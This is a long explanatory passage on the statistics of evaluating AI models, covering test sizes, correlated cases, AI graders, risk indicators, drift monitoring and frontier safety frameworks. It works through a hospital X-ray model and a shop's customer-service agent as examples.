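The shop can allow one failure if it plans from the start to run 473 tests, but it can't plan for 299 and then extend to 473 after seeing one failure. That would give the agent two chances to pass, and an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

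### How many cases a test needs

A test can also be too small to settle anything. The number of cases it needs depends on the margin between the target and the model's true miss rate, which the hospital has to estimate beforehand. Let $p_0$ be the target and $p_1$ the true rate. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the target, the hospital needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

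cases. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% one-sided confidence and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. Like the derivation in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, this formula uses the normal distribution, which is accurate enough for planning. The table applies it to the 5% target and the new scanner, which produces about ten pneumonia cases a day.

| True miss rate | Cases needed | Time on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
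| 2% | 250 | 25 days |
| 3% | 630 | 9 weeks |
| 4% | 2,740 | 9 months |
| 4.5% | 11,360 | 3 years |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If the model's true rate on the new scanner is 4%, the hospital may be better off asking the supplier for an improved model than spending nine months proving that this one is barely good enough.

The hospital could have foreseen the inconclusive result. With 400 cases, a model can miss at most 12 and still pass, and a model with a true miss rate of 4% has only about a 19% chance of staying within that limit.

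The portable test, by contrast, collected more cases than it needed. At 1.6 cases a day, collecting 400 took about eight months. By the same formula, roughly 110 cases, or ten weeks of testing, would have given an 80% chance of showing that a miss rate of 11% was above the target.

### Many tests and repeated attempts

Looking at the portable results early would therefore have revealed the problem sooner. But if a team can declare a pass whenever the results look good, each extra look gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The hospital can avoid this by stopping early only when there are too many misses, and declaring a pass only at the planned end. If it wants two chances to declare a pass, it should require 97.5% confidence at each.

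Testing many conditions creates a similar problem. Suppose a model is exactly at its target in 20 conditions, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly giving the verdict "missed". If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. The hospital has targets for five of its six tests, so it would allow an error rate of 1% in each of those five. The verdicts on the fixed scanners and portable machines both still hold at this stricter level.

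Whether a team needs the correction depends on the decision it will make. If the hospital approves the model separately for each machine, every extra test is another chance of a wrong approval. If it approves the model only when the model passes all five tests, it needs no correction against wrong approval, because a model that is too poor in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that condition, and so of being approved. However, requiring all five passes also makes a good model less likely to be approved. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all of them only about a third of the time.

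The number of comparisons grows even faster when language models are compared with each other, since six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends first fitting one statistical model to all the scores to test whether the language models differ at all. In its comparison of six models, the choice of analysis could change which ranking claims the data supported.

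Reusing a test set also gives a model more chances to pass, though less obviously. If the supplier retrains the model after each failure and the hospital tests every version on the same 400 images, a version may eventually pass because it happens to suit those images. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes adjusting a test's prompts or settings on the items used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends keeping separate items for the final test that nobody looks at while making adjustments. NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026). The hospital needs new images for each final decision, even if it keeps the old ones for finding faults.

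### Related cases and repeated runs

The exact method assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 fixed-scanner images came from only 200 patients, with five X-rays each. A model that misses a patient's faint pneumonia on Monday may well miss it again on Tuesday, so the second image adds little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as

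$$1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. Ten misses in 333 cases give an upper bound just over 5%, which changes the verdict from "met" to "not settled". The hospital avoids the problem by choosing one image per patient at random.

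Language model tests often contain related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for this. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with each problem in ten languages, but only 1.10 for another reading test, so a team has to calculate it from its own results. The team also needs enough groups of related questions, usually at least about 50 according to *GYROval*, because clustered errors tend to be too small when there are few groups.

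Repeated runs of a language model need the same care. Suppose the shop runs its 100 customer-service tasks ten times each, and the agent always passes 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. The standard error of the pass rate is 3 percentage points, because the shop still has only 100 tasks, and another 100 might have included six or fourteen that the agent can't do. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would wrongly give about 0.9 points. For the same reason, 100 refund tasks run three times each don't satisfy the rule of 299 tests without a failure. In the worst case, they show only that the failure rate is below 3%.

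Repetition is still useful when an agent sometimes passes a task and sometimes fails it. With $n$ unrelated tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much tasks differ in difficulty and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. In an example where difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but that no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The shop should average the runs for each task first and calculate the standard error from those averages.

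*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of answers and found that when two models are compared question by question, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs rather than between questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half of the questions have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each model is run once and only their overall averages are compared. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

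The hospital can use the same kind of comparison for its blur tests, which use the same patients as the baseline. Suppose mild blur causes 20 new misses among the 1,000 cases and removes five old ones, so the total rises from 30 to 45. The upper bound is then about 5.7%, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the model meets the 5% target. But if blur made no difference, at least 20 of the 25 changed results would be new misses only 0.2% of the time, so the hospital can conclude that mild blur harms the model's performance.

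Some teams try to avoid repeated runs by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that answers can still vary at that setting, for example because of how the provider groups requests. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

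How a team combines runs also has to match its target. An agent that completes a task 60% of the time will succeed at least once in five runs 99% of the time, but in all five only 8% of the time. Since the shop's agent can't retry a failed conversation, the shop should use the average success rate.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can make a correct answer count as a miss. Suppose ten of the 400 new-scanner cases don't actually show pneumonia, and the model correctly leaves nine of them unflagged. Nine of its 16 apparent misses are then labelling errors. The corrected result is 7 misses in 390 cases, with an upper bound of about 3.4%, so the model meets its target.

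Labelling errors can also hide misses. If the radiologists and the model overlook the same faint pneumonia, the image counts as healthy and the miss isn't counted. Rechecking only the 16 apparent misses could therefore lower the miss rate but never raise it, so the hospital should have someone recheck a random sample of all the images without seeing the model's output. The industrial standard ASTM E2334 (2023) describes how to adjust the bounds for labelling errors when a team already has reliable figures for how often they occur.

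### AI graders that make mistakes

The shop can check a refund against its database, but deciding whether the agent explained the returns policy correctly requires someone to read the conversation. Many teams use another language model as the grader, or judge, because it can read thousands of conversations cheaply. If the true failure rate is $r$, and the judge catches a share $s$ of the failures but wrongly fails a share $f$ of the good conversations, the failure rate it reports will average

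$$sr + f(1-r)$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 4% of good conversations. If the agent gives wrong information in 5% of conversations, the measured failure rate will be about 8.3%. Now suppose a more lenient judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good conversations. An agent with a true failure rate of 6% would have a measured rate of about 4.5%, so it would appear to meet a 5% target.

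Using more conversations doesn't correct this error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. For most values of the true score, confidence intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it. Intervals that used 200 human-labelled answers to estimate and allow for those errors contained the true score about 95% of the time.

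To decide whether an agent meets a target, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the target into a limit on the failure rate that the judge reports. They first calculate $t' = st + f(1-t)$, the rate the judge would report for an agent exactly at the target $t$. They then subtract an allowance for chance:

$$t' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{t'(1-t')}{n_J} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

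The first term under the square root covers uncertainty from the $n_J$ conversations that only the judge has marked. The other two cover uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, which is estimated from $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ good conversations that people have also marked.

Suppose the shop's stricter judge marks 10,000 conversations, and people check it by marking 100 failures and 400 good conversations. The limit is then 6.7%. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 400 good conversations, so having people mark more of those would reduce it far more than having the judge mark another 10,000.

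The judge may not be worth using. If the agent's true failure rate is 3%, this test has about a 54% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%, compared with about 67% if people mark 500 randomly chosen conversations without a judge. When failures are rare, a judge that wrongly fails even a few conversations in every hundred makes the failure rate hard to estimate. A judge that wrongly failed only 1% would raise the chance to about 95%. Lee and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the task. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined gave more precise estimates than human marking alone, but on an easier set, one of them did.

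These corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates in the test as it had when people checked it. A judge checked on English conversations may do worse in Vietnamese, so the shop has to check it in both languages. The shop also has to choose its judge using different conversations from those it uses to estimate the error rates, or it may pick the judge that happened to do best on them.

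The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they did not account for such choices. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), consistent differences in how generously judges scored accounted for more than 94% of the variance in one test's results under the test's default settings. If the shop changes its judge, it should mark the old conversations again before concluding that the agent has improved.

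### Conditions nobody tested

A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation within the tested condition. The 4.05% bound for the fixed scanners applies to patients like those in the test, with the same equipment and model version. If the hospital collected all its cases in summer, the bound doesn't apply to a winter epidemic in which the disease looks different.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate of the second has a wider confidence interval because a different selection of questions would give a different score. The wider interval still doesn't account for kinds of questions that the test left out.

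Collecting more data from the fixed scanners doesn't help with this. If the hospital tested 10,000 fixed-scanner cases and the model again missed 3%, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to about 3.3%, but the model would still miss about 11% on the portable machines.

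## Choosing key risk indicators, setting their limits and tracking them in use

The model missed 3% of pneumonia cases on the fixed scanners and 11% on the portable machines, so its overall miss rate will rise if the wards use portable machines for a larger share of scans. That share is therefore an obvious key risk indicator (KRI), and staff can count it every evening. The hospital still has to choose other indicators, set the values at which it will act, and decide how often to check them.

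### What makes a good indicator

A good KRI has a stated link to harm, gives early warning, is easy to measure and is hard to manipulate. The share of portable images is linked to harm because each extra percentage point adds about 0.08 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The number of staff logins to the software is just as easy to count, but nobody could say what a rise would mean for patients.

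Beasley and colleagues recommend looking for early signals by starting from a loss that has already happened and working back to its causes. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain watches petrol prices because its customers eat out less when fuel takes more of their income. The hospital can trace a missed pneumonia back to a portable image, then to a ward that started using portable machines, and then to the order for those machines. The order gives months of warning, whereas the share of portable images changes only once the machines are in use. But an order is less closely linked to harm, since the ward may only be replacing an old machine.

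Counting portable images takes almost no effort if each image file records which machine produced it. Using the files also makes the count harder to manipulate. If exceeding a limit means radiologists must read more images without the model, the radiology department has a reason to keep the recorded share low. Beasley and colleagues describe the people who manage a risk as the least objective source of data about it, so someone outside the department should produce the count. The hospital also needs a written rule on whether repeated X-rays count, because including repeats from the fixed scanners would lower the portable share.

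Several other signals are worth considering.

| Signal | Why a rise may warn of harm | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift, such as a growing portable share | The model may do worse on the new mix of images | Many changes in the inputs are harmless |
| Share of images that software marks as unfamiliar | The hospital's tests may not cover them | The software overlooks some unfamiliar images and marks some ordinary ones |
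| Cases in which radiologists override the model | The model may be making more errors | Overrides fall if radiologists stop checking |
| Complaints from the wards | Doctors see patients whose illness doesn't match the reading | Complaints come late, and many people never make one |
| Near misses, which are cases the model misses and the second reader catches | Each would have gone uncaught without the reader | Near misses fall if the reader gets worse |

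If a model misses 5% of 20 pneumonia cases a day, a second reader who catches 90% of the misses produces 0.9 near misses a day and lets 0.1 cases through. If tiredness lowers the catch rate to 60%, near misses fall to 0.6 a day while uncaught cases rise to 0.4. A manager who watched only the near misses would think things had improved. The hospital can check the reader separately by adding old images of pneumonias that the model missed to the reader's usual cases.

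Complaints to the online shop are similarly unlikely to reveal duplicate refunds. A customer who doesn't receive a refund will probably complain, but one who receives it twice has no reason to.

No single indicator is likely to capture a whole risk, so Beasley and colleagues advise reading several together and giving more weight to those that have predicted trouble before. They suggest starting with one or two for each of an organisation's five to ten largest risks. They also warn that a badly designed indicator can create a false sense of security, and that a good one can lose its value as circumstances change.

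### Deriving the amber and red limits

Let $s$ be the portable share of the images the model reads. If pneumonia is as common on portable images as on the others, $s$ is also the portable share of pneumonia cases. The model's overall miss rate, in percent, is then $3(1-s) + 11s$. At today's 8% share, that comes to about 3.6%. The red limit is the share at which it reaches the 5% the hospital permits:

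$$3(1-s) + 11s = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.25$$

The true miss rates may be higher than the measured ones. For the amber limit, the hospital therefore uses the upper confidence bounds from its tests, 4.05% and 13.9%:

$$4.05(1-s) + 13.9s = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.096$$

The hospital rounds this to 10%. Above the amber limit, it can no longer be confident that the overall miss rate is within 5%. Above the red limit, its best estimate is that the rate is too high.

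The amber limit is cautious because it assumes that both tests overstated the model's performance. Allowing for chance in the two tests jointly gives a limit of roughly 14%, but the only drawback of the more cautious limit is an early investigation. The red limit is less cautious, since at a 25% share the true overall miss rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. The hospital has to use the time between the two limits, which would be 15 months if the share rose by one point a month. But a broken fixed scanner could push the share past both limits in a day.

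The shortfall on portable images still needs a mitigation plan, whatever their share. The share limits protect the hospital's overall tolerance in the meantime.

Both limits also depend on figures that can change. If a quarter of portable images showed pneumonia instead of a tenth, the portable images, now 8% of the total, would contain 20% of the cases, and the red limit would fall to about 10% of images. If the second reader caught only 80% of the model's misses, the permitted miss rate would be 2.5%. The model misses more than that on the fixed scanners alone, so it would exceed the permitted rate even with no portable images. The hospital should recalculate the limits whenever it has new figures for the model, the reader or the number of cases.

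### Why ready-made limits may not fit

Many organisations use a general measure of change with conventional limits instead. The best known is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. A bank may have to wait a year to see which borrowers default, so in the meantime it checks whether its current customers resemble those it used to build the model. It divides them into $k$ groups, for example by income, and compares each group's current share $p_j$ with its original share $q_j$:

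$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

By convention, a value below 0.10 means the population is stable, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

The hospital has two groups, portable and other images, with original shares of 8% and 92%. At the amber limit, the index is

$$(0.10-0.08)\ln\frac{0.10}{0.08} + (0.90-0.92)\ln\frac{0.90}{0.92} \approx 0.005$$

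| Portable share | Estimated overall miss rate | PSI | Conventional reading | Hospital's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 0.15 | Moderate change | – |
| 8% | 3.6% | 0 | Stable | – |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.005 | Stable | Amber |
| 25% | 5.0% | 0.23 | Moderate change | Red |

A hospital that relied on the conventional bands would see no change at its amber limit and only a moderate one at its red limit. The index would first reach 0.10 when the portable share rose to between 18% and 19%. It would also indicate a moderate change if the share fell to 1%, although the model would then miss fewer cases.

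The index's formula doesn't include the model's errors, so its bands need not match any particular target. The upper band begins at a share of about 26%, which is close to the red limit only by coincidence. If the model missed 21% of cases on portable images instead of 11%, the red limit would fall to about 11%, where the index is only 0.01.

Du Pisanie and colleagues state that such measures detect a change in the population but don't show how it affects the model's predictions. They give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on every potential customer for marketing. A model that treats recent checks as a warning sign would then rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances had changed. They also note that both usual ways of interpreting these measures have drawn criticism. Fixed bands are hard to justify statistically, and significance tests are of doubtful use with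 the very large samples that banks often have. Deriving limits from the permitted miss rate avoids both problems but requires an estimate of how well the model performs on each group.

### Avoiding too many false alarms

Even a well-chosen limit produces false alarms if staff compare it with too few images. At a true share of 8%, a day's 200 images include 16 portable ones on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The daily count exceeds the amber limit of 20 on 12% of days and reaches or exceeds it on 18%. Staff would have to investigate a false alarm about once a week, and they would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

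A weekly count works much better. Among 1,400 images, the average number of portable images is 112 and the amber limit is 140. The count would exceed that limit by chance in only about 0.3% of weeks, or about once every six years. If the true share rose to 12%, the count would still pass the limit in the first full week about 99% of the time. Staff can check the red limit every day, since a true share of 8% would almost never produce more than 50 portable images out of 200.

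These figures assume that images are independent, but the portable share may be higher at weekends, when outpatient clinics are closed. Weekly counts even out that pattern but not longer ones, such as a busy winter. The hospital should therefore check how often its limits would have raised an alarm in past records from ordinary periods.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, reaches a similar conclusion. It tested a monitor that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when their total crosses a limit. The monitor tracked a gap in model performance between patients with different types of insurance. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, but raised 27 false alarms. The balance between detection and false alarms differed so much between groups of patients that the study recommends no default setting. It advises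 fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and calibrating the monitor on the organisation's own patients. It also warns against aiming for no false alarms, because a monitor that never raises one may react so slowly that a failing model stays in use.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that the false-alarm rate of the conventional PSI bands depends on the number of categories and the size of the samples. For ten equally common categories and a fixed baseline, chance alone would push the index above 0.10 on about a third of days with 100 images a day, but on only about 2% of days with 200. In the experiments of *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the index raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches contained fewer than 200 samples. In the same study, applying the Bonferroni correction to three other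 detectors greatly reduced their false alarms but made them less able to detect real changes.

Using longer time windows can also delay detection. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) used 30-day windows and treated the declaration of a state of emergency as the start of a real shift. With a threshold chosen in advance, the monitor raised no false alarms before the declaration but missed the shift in 27 of the 479 windows that followed. It missed none of the 449 windows counted from 30 days after the declaration. The first windows after the declaration still contained mostly older images, which diluted the change.

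### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An image file shows which machine produced it, but may not show that a software update changed the contrast or that a patient has a new type of implant. OOD detectors are meant to find such images by scoring how unfamiliar each one looks. The hospital could use the share of images that score above a chosen threshold as a KRI.

Many detectors rely on the model already in use. Some measure how far an image's features, the model's internal description of it, are from those of the training images. Others treat low confidence in the model's answer as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach tests whether an input comes from a different source. An unfamiliar image can have ordinary features, and the model can be confidently wrong about it. The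 model can also have low confidence about a familiar image because the image is ambiguous.

One experiment trained a model to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to pick out dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned the features that separate them. The same study tested confidence-based detectors on 14 larger image models. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

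Li and colleagues found that neither using larger models nor combining the two approaches removed the problem. They also tried training a model to be unsure about a collection of unusual images. This improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but not in content, so it would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants its model to work on a new scanner. They advise first deciding whether the model should handle a change or only flag it, and give images from different hospitals as an example of a change it should handle.

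Their criticism is strongest when someone is deciding whether to trust the model on a particular image, but a KRI only needs the overall share of flagged images to change. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the hospital's images became unfamiliar, the flagged share would rise from 5% to 8.5%, or from 70 to 119 images a week, which is far more than chance would explain.

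Some changes wouldn't raise the flagged share. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it examples from a different collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the new ones. The hospital can therefore treat a rising share as a reason to investigate, but a steady share doesn't show that nothing has changed. Before relying on a detector, the hospital should check whether it responds to the portable and new-scanner images already collected.

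### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

The formula behind the hospital's limits estimates performance without new labels. It weights the miss rates from old, labelled images to match today's mix of machines. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it works as long as the miss rate for each type of image stays the same.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a method that is right for a covariate shift will be wrong when the frequency of the condition changes, and the two shifts can look the same in the inputs. Suppose the model normally flags about 37 images a day, including 18 of the 180 without pneumonia, and one week it flags 55 a day. If pneumonia has become more common but looks the same, there are about 40 cases a day and the model misses 1.2 of them. If instead flagged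 and unflagged images are each as likely to show pneumonia as before, the model misses about 0.5 cases a day.

The data can also change because of a fault in the software that prepares it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this using a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match customers with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

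They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and uses the old record's known outcome for the new one. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
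|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one kind of change, but for the other kind it did worse than assuming no change. Neither was useful when both kinds happened together.

They solve this by reproducing the changes in old data whose outcomes are known. Engineers first use the software's logs to find out what went wrong, such as a failure to match 30% of customers. They introduce the same fault into the old records, then weight those records to match the current customers, using only information that the fault didn't affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. By leaving out one fault at a time, they can also estimate how much each repair would help.

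Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real datasets. The results below are for missing data and show the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Reproducing both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Streaming customers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

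The method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data.

A 12-week simulation showed how the method might work in practice. The researchers introduced five faults, and the true outcomes arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the software failed to match many customers with their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. A change in how the software recorded payment methods had a larger effect. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Performance would have dropped even without the added faults.

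That failure is serious because sudden drops are what a hospital most needs to notice. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which is harder to do in real use. When four faults occurred together, the average error fell as the researchers identified more of them.

The study didn't cover images, but the hospital could apply the same idea. If a software update started cropping the edges of X-rays, staff could crop the old labelled images in the same way and measure the miss rate that day. They would still need radiologists to label a random sample of new images every week, because the estimate can't account for a change that nobody has identified.

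### Paired thresholds for the most capable general models

Developers of the most capable general models face a harder version of this problem, because they want to prevent some harms from happening even once. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, propose using the model's capabilities as the main KRI. Once a capability reaches its threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards meet a matching threshold for a key control indicator (KCI). If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they meet it.

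If portable images made up half the total at the hospital, the model would miss 7% of cases, or 1.4 a day. To keep uncaught cases at the tolerated 0.1 a day, the second reader would have to catch about 93% of the misses instead of 90%. In general, fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example about cyberattacks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must protect it against theft to a specified security level, to keep the chance of it causing $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year. To connect the test score with the damage, experts would break an attack into steps and estimate how much the model helps with each. They might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software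 into a large company by ten percentage points.

The hospital's 3% and 11% are based on hundreds of labelled cases, whereas the developer would have to rely heavily on expert judgement. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such numerical links are hard to establish with current methods. They also recommend tracking signals outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models, because the risk can rise even when the model stays the same.

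### What developers' safety frameworks contain

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers published an assessment of how closely companies follow this approach (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the item, 25% if it partly addresses it with limited information, and 100% if it fully meets the criterion. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

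Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies did much better at describing thresholds in words than at quantifying them.

| What the framework should define | Best score for a description in words | Best score for a definition in numbers | Companies scoring 10% or less for numbers |
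|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds (KRIs) | 50% | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model (KCIs) | 90% | 50% | 11 of 12 |
| Safeguards against misuse (KCIs) | 75% | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| Risk tolerance | 75% | 0% | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic shared the best score for numerical capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Other companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

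SaferAI was judging companies against its own proposal, and some of the same people worked on both papers. The assessment discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Another team might choose different criteria or weights, so the overall ranking deserves less confidence than the finding about missing numbers, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks. The scores also cover only what companies have published. A company may have stricter limits internally, or may not follow the ones it has announced.

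Some companies removed numbers when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate, but the next version of its framework referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. xAI's final framework left out specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. A 2026 revision of the assessment adds that the third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause development even if competitors continued. Anthropic published detailed reasons for the change. The scores don't reflect this version because the assessment period had already closed.

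Developers and their supporters have several arguments against fixing numbers too early. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory and so gave them no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's essay on Anthropic's new policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. For instance, if crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

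The concern about early numbers is reasonable, and the PSI shows how a limit can become standard practice without a sound derivation. But a vague threshold leaves at least as much room for convenient interpretation, and outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it. A company could publish a provisional number with its reasoning and a review date, as the hospital recalculates its 25% limit when its figures change. The Forum's objection would remain, since it applies equally to a well-founded number. Resolving it would require competitors to accept similar limits or a regulator to impose them.

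## Writing and carrying out a mitigation plan after a shortfall

The hospital's model missed 44 of 400 pneumonia cases on the portable machines, so the hospital needs a mitigation plan. The result on the new scanner was inconclusive, so the model needs more testing there. Patients keep arriving while staff investigate, so the order of the hospital's actions affects how many are harmed.

### From a failed test to a closed shortfall

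Staff first confirm the result, which should take days rather than weeks. They check that the test used the right version of the model at its normal setting, and that the software passed the portable images on without cropping or resizing them. A radiologist also rechecks the labels on a random sample of all the test images. Correcting labelling errors is unlikely to change this conclusion, because the lower bound on the miss rate would still be above 5% even if 16 of the 44 apparent misses turned out not to be pneumonia.

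To protect patients while these checks are being done, the hospital has a radiologist read all 16 daily portable images without the model, starting on the first day. If the result turns out to be wrong, the hospital has lost a few hours of a radiologist's time.

The restriction should apply only where the problem occurs. At the measured miss rates of 3% and 11%, the model misses about 0.73 cases a day across the hospital, and the second reader also misses about 27 of these a year. The board tolerates about 37 a year, so the hospital has no reason to switch the model off for the fixed scanners.

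A human reader may be no safer than the model. If a tired radiologist misses 15% of pneumonias on portable images, sending the images to that person makes things worse. The hospital can measure the radiologist's miss rate by mixing 100 of the old test cases into their usual list. Meanwhile, the second reader keeps checking every portable image.

Next, staff look for the cause, choose a remedy and test the repaired model on new images. If the result meets the criterion in the plan, the hospital marks the shortfall as resolved. It may extend the plan if the test is unfinished for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a broken machine. If the model fails again, the hospital permanently stops using it on portable images by removing them from the model's approved operating conditions.

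### Finding the cause

The blur tests help to show whether patient movement is causing the misses. Staff can also compare the model's results for patients who had both a fixed-scanner and a portable X-ray within a day. If the model flags the fixed-scanner images but misses the portable ones, the machine or the patient's position is a more likely cause than the illness, which will usually have changed little.

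Staff also need to know whether the model still ranks the images correctly. Most such models give each image a score and flag those above a threshold. On portable images, all the scores may be lower, with pneumonias still scoring higher than healthy lungs. Lowering the threshold would then solve most of the problem. If pneumonias and healthy lungs get similar scores, no threshold can separate them, and the model itself has to change.

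The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model's use | Harm in a condition that staff can recognise beforehand, such as a type of machine | The model's benefits in that condition |
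| Send cases to people | The same, and also cases in which the model is unsure | Staff time, and the readers' own mistakes |
| Change the alert threshold | Too many misses, if the model still ranks patients well | More false alarms |
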